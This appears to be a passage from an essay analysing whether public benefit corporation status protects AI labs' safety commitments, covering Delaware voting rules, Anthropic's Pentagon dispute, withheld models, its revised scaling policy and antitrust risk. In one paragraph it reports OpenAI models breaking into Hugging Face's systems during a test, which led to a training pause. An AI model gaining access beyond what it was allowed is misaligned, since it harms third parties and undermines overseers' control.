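Both rules measure votes in favor against all outstanding stock, including shares whose owners don't vote. If holders of 800 million of Larkfield's billion shares voted, the old rule would have required about 667 million votes in favor, or 83 percent of those cast. The present rule would require just over 500 million, or about 63 percent.

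The reform was meant to attract companies that feared they could never adopt or drop the status, but it also weakened the promise for anyone relying on it. The law no longer gives special protection to the wording of the public benefit, so a company can keep the status and reword its mission by the same majority. Willison found that Anthropic changed the ending of its stated benefit after 2021 but kept the commitment to develop AI responsibly. A majority could vote to delete that commitment. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of each class of shares to change a specific benefit.

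A lab can also drop the status by merging into an ordinary company. In Delaware, that usually needs the same majority, as does moving the company to another state. A buyer could keep a lab as a PBC subsidiary but, as its only stockholder, could end the status at any time.

Someone who opposed the change could sue the directors for proposing it. The safe harbor would probably protect the directors, because a PBC board's decision to give up the status is a decision about how to balance the three interests. A court would not necessarily review the decision more closely because a controlling stockholder supported it. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, although the plaintiffs argued that the move would shield its controller and directors from future lawsuits.

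A company can make its public benefit status harder to drop. Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, and stockholders can then remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. A lab could restore the two-thirds rule in its charter, or let a named class of stock veto any change of status.

### Whose votes Anthropic and OpenAI would need

If four of Anthropic's seven founders agreed on how to vote their special share, they could secure stockholder approval to drop public benefit corporation status even if every public investor voted against it. Employees hold a class of stock that votes on limited matters, so they would have a say only if dropping the status is one of them.

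Getting the board's approval would be the harder step. The trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, so the founders would need that fourth director to vote with theirs. If that seat were empty and the chief executive still had a tie-breaking vote, the founders could send the amendment to stockholders without a vote from any director the trust elected.

Delaware's 2013 statute required two-thirds of each class of stock to approve dropping PBC status. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only share of Class T stock, so it could have blocked the change under that rule. Amazon and Google, major holders of the nonvoting Class N stock, might have been able to block it too. Delaware's present law gives a class its own vote mainly when an amendment would harm rights that belong to that class. The state's Supreme Court read this narrowly in 2024, in a case about Fox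 and Snap, when it held that holders of nonvoting stock had no separate vote on limiting officers' liability. Ending PBC status would leave the trust's right to elect directors intact, so the trust probably has no veto by law.

The amendment would still seriously weaken the trust. Its directors would keep their seats but could no longer defend a costly precaution simply because it protected the public. The 2024 version of the charter required 75 percent of the board to approve changes to the rules on the trust, but that requirement might not cover dropping PBC status, which changes a different part of the charter. Unless the charter adopted at the listing sets a separate requirement for dropping the status, the trust's best defense is to keep a fourth director who would refuse to propose the amendment.

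OpenAI's status would be harder to drop. Its PBC cannot change its public benefit without the OpenAI Foundation's written approval, and deleting the benefit would surely count as changing it. The Foundation also appoints the directors who would have to propose the amendment. If votes follow ownership, the Foundation and Microsoft together held enough stock after the 2025 reorganization to approve the amendment on their own. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed, and could go to court in that time.

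Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could drop the status as quietly as xAI did. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to send its stockholders a proxy statement before a vote on dropping it and report the amendment to securities regulators within days. OpenAI is private, but it would have to notify the state. Both also have "PBC" in their legal names, which they would presumably have to change.

### Other companies that have switched

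Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, used the easier rules soon after they took effect. Its stockholders approved a switch to PBC status in January 2021 with about 99 percent of the votes cast, and the next month it became the first listed company to convert. United Therapeutics, a drugmaker, also converted later that year.

Laureate Education, which operates universities, became a PBC in 2015 and in 2017 was the first company to list its shares as one. It has since gone back to being an ordinary corporation.

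Veeva's vote suggests that investors will accept a change of legal form when management recommends it and expects no loss of profit. But when activists have proposed that large companies become PBCs against their boards' advice, the proposals have usually won only a few percent of the vote. If investors generally follow the board, its recommendation also matters a great deal when a company wants to drop PBC status.

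These companies are poor guides to what would happen at a lab that had just given up billions of dollars for safety. Veeva's investors had no reason to think that its new status would cost them money, but Etsy's activist investors did, and they made the company abandon its plan to become a PBC. A lab's investors would have the most reason to end the status just after its directors had used it to put safety ahead of profit.

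## Have AI labs with this status given up profit for safety?

Anthropic has given up revenue at least three times for reasons of safety or principle, but in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI has delayed models and once halted training, though it has published little about what this cost. No stockholder appears to have sued the directors of either company over these decisions, so no judge has had to decide whether PBC status protects the directors. An ordinary company could probably have defended all of these decisions too.

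### The Pentagon's terms

Military and intelligence agencies used Anthropic's model Claude for work such as analyzing intelligence and planning operations. The company's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models.

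In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, released on February 26, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current AI is not reliable enough to control such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law still allowed it. He refused knowing that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

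The Pentagon applied that label in March under two laws, and the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, put the canceled contract at $200 million. The indirect losses could have been much larger, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might also have had to drop Claude. Anthropic's chief financial officer told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Another executive said one partner had switched to a rival's model, eliminating more than $100 million in expected business.

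These executives wanted a judge to lift the label, so they had reason to emphasize the damage. The company could also absorb a loss of that size. Mowshowitz reports that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

The courts have disagreed about the label. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during important military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels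 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Neither case concerns the directors' duties. PBC status can protect a board from its stockholders, but not from a government that opposes its decision.

If a stockholder had sued over the lost business, informed directors with no personal stake would almost certainly have won under the safe harbor. The board of an ordinary corporation would have had a good defense too, because it could have argued that refusing protected the business. A weapon that killed the wrong people because Claude failed could ruin the company's reputation, and some staff might leave if the company helped with mass surveillance. Google, an ordinary corporation, decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested.

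PBC status would help most with the surveillance limit, since Amodei defended that limit by appealing to democratic values, not to benefits for Anthropic. But he did not mention the company's legal form, and it is unclear whether the board voted on the refusal.

In the same statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He gave no date for the decision and said it was meant to defend America's lead in AI. An ordinary board could have justified the same decision as protecting the company's technology and its standing in Washington.

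### Models that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it formed a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing code against such attacks. It announced no plans for a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

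Less than three months later, on June 9, the company released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as its new Mythos 5. Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests, such as some about hacking or biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 but offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

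This resembles the hypothetical case of the hospital model. Anthropic has not published a figure for what the delay cost, though its founders told investors that the company gave up substantial revenue. The company probably also gained something, since the limited release drew attention to how capable the model was, and Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of the company's Opus models.

Companies without this status have held back products for similar reasons. In 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Amazon suspended police use of its own. An ordinary AI lab could have justified a delay like Anthropic's by pointing to the lawsuits it would face if criminals used its model to break into a bank.

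On June 12, the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to the Substack essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company later restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations with the government's approval. The suspension may have cost Anthropic money, but because the government ordered it, it is not evidence of what the company's directors would give up voluntarily.

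### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up its strongest safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, dating from September 2023, had set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not implement them, regardless of what other labs did.

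On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave more technical reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described RAND's highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". The company wrote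 that it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to some delays, but they depend on competitors. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

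If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, although it thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments in favor of arguments it found reasonable, but he credited it for saying so openly instead of silently breaking its old promise. Anthropic has since tightened other parts of the policy. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so they could not have vetoed the February rewrite.

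A stockholder who wanted more safety would have had little chance of overturning that rewrite. The policy was voluntary, and directors who studied the question could say they had balanced all three interests. An ordinary company's directors could have made the same change. In April 2025, before its business became a PBC, OpenAI adopted a similar escape clause in its safety framework, which allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

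Anthropic still holds that one lab should not pause alone. In June 2026 it called a worldwide slowdown "likely" good but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The following month Amodei and several other founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's share offering documents.

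### OpenAI's record

OpenAI made its clearest sacrifice after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

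OpenAI does not appear to have published the cost of that pause. Almost any company whose software had attacked another firm would stop to find out why, so the episode is weak evidence that PBC status made a difference. OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners, much as Anthropic does.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee exists because OpenAI's business is not an ordinary company, so the delays it requested may be better evidence. But OpenAI has disclosed too little about them for outsiders to tell whether the committee gave up weeks of valuable sales or caught a problem that the company would have fixed anyway.

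On the other side, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during its restructuring. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he did not think the change mattered much, because the state attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The change cost stockholders nothing and did not make any particular model more dangerous, so it is a poor measure of the company's conduct.

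### Pressures that remain

The safe harbor protects directors from stockholders' lawsuits, but a lab must still pay its bills during a delay. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash he counted in its offering documents. The company does not owe all of that at once, but it will need years of growing revenue or more money from investors, and a long pause would put both at risk.

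A lab can also lose customers quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. He attributed the slowdown partly to strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models. Directors who delay a model must therefore expect some business customers to leave, and some may not return.

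Labs pay their staff partly in stock, which gives employees a financial reason to oppose a costly delay. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Many may have supported Altman for other reasons. But a board that needs its researchers has to consider their financial interests, even if no researcher could win a lawsuit against it.

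Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price adds to these pressures. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and harder to recruit people by offering them stock. The founders' votes protect them from removal by angry investors, but investors can still decline to buy the shares.

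Sharma proposes that before boards approve a launch, they have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including ongoing computing bills, obligations to customers and the effect on employees' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board has in practice lost much of its freedom to order it.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's pledge will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The Pentagon dispute has already been costly, but Anthropic was then a private company growing very fast, and its directors have not yet had to explain a similar loss to public stockholders.

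### The September 2026 antitrust suit

Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to pause together, even if each fears that rivals would overtake it during a pause of its own. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that took over xAI's products. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

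Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against such agreements, does not apply to a company that acts alone, as a lab does when it withholds its own model. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need to allege facts suggesting a real agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition, and *Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the government. If the subscribers have only public statements to rely on, their case looks weak.

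A private pact to pause would be much riskier for the labs, and its safety purpose might not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to poorly built and unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI labs could argue that a temporary pause or a shared testing standard differs from a ban on bidding, but they would be taking a large legal risk.

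PBC status provides no exemption, because Section 365 governs what directors owe their own company and its stockholders. Two of the four defendants, Google and SpaceXAI, are not PBCs. A director who knowingly approved an illegal pact would breach the duty of loyalty, however much the pact helped the public.

These rules affect what labs can offer each other. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff could argue that this statement invited competitors to make an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions carries less legal risk, because the company can read what they publish and decide alone. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow safety talks, while Altman has said that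 safety work does not need to wait for one.

### What studies of other PBCs have found

Research on PBCs in other industries mostly covers their promises, reports and funding, and seldom how much profit they give up. For example, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's study of charters shows how vague the promises are, but it doesn't show whether PBCs behave better than ordinary companies with similar managers.

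Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that nearly 300 PBCs had together raised about $2.5 billion in venture capital from 2013 to 2019. Their backers included conventional profit-seeking funds. That suggests the form does not deter investors, but this may be because they expect it to cost them little. These companies together also raised less than Anthropic can now take in from customers in a single month.

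In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray checked whether about a hundred benefit corporations had followed one of the simplest rules, their state's requirement to publish a report on their social performance. Fewer than a tenth had. Many of the companies were tiny and may not have known about the rule, but xAI, which had far more money, did not deliver its reports either.

No study appears to have compared how much profit PBCs and similar ordinary companies give up. Such a comparison would be difficult because founders who care about a social purpose are more likely to choose PBC status, so any difference might be due to the founders rather than the law.

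### What the sceptics say, and the reply

The same problem affects the evidence from AI labs. Amodei might have refused the Pentagon even if he ran an ordinary company, and sceptics can point out that nothing in the dispute required PBC status. Defenders can reply that the status makes it easier for directors to support a chief executive who does this, even if the company never mentions it publicly. Only the boards' private discussions could show how often that happens.

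A narrower criticism is that Anthropic has given up profit to limit how people use finished models, but not to slow the development of the next one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts that the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions. The essay's question is who will keep the authority to slow or stop work on its next model, and whether anyone outside the company would notice if they used it. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic continued to train stronger successors to Mythos while restricting Mythos itself.

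Fried doubts that special protections for a mission are worth having. He told Gioino that the trust could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Gioino also reports, from Fried's paper with Reiter, that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave outside guardians such power when they founded companies after leaving OpenAI. Both are among the people best placed to know whether such guardians help, although they may simply have wanted control of their own companies.

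Anthropic has replied to demands for a unilateral pause by arguing that it could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced systems. This argument would be right if rivals kept going and the careful lab's safety work mattered a great deal. But any lab can use it, at any level of danger, as long as one competitor keeps going.

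The disagreement therefore depends largely on how rivals would respond to a pause. OpenAI's similar limits on its own cyber-capable models suggest that restraint can become common practice when labs give up fairly little profit, although both labs may have reacted independently to the same danger. Nobody has tested whether a long pause in training would spread the same way.

Anthropic's remaining commitments would matter most if it developed a highly capable model well ahead of everyone else. It has promised to delay in that situation until it can make a strong case for safety. Mowshowitz reads its business plan as an attempt to get that far ahead. If it succeeded, keeping the promise would require its directors to give up a commercial lead that the company had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to win.
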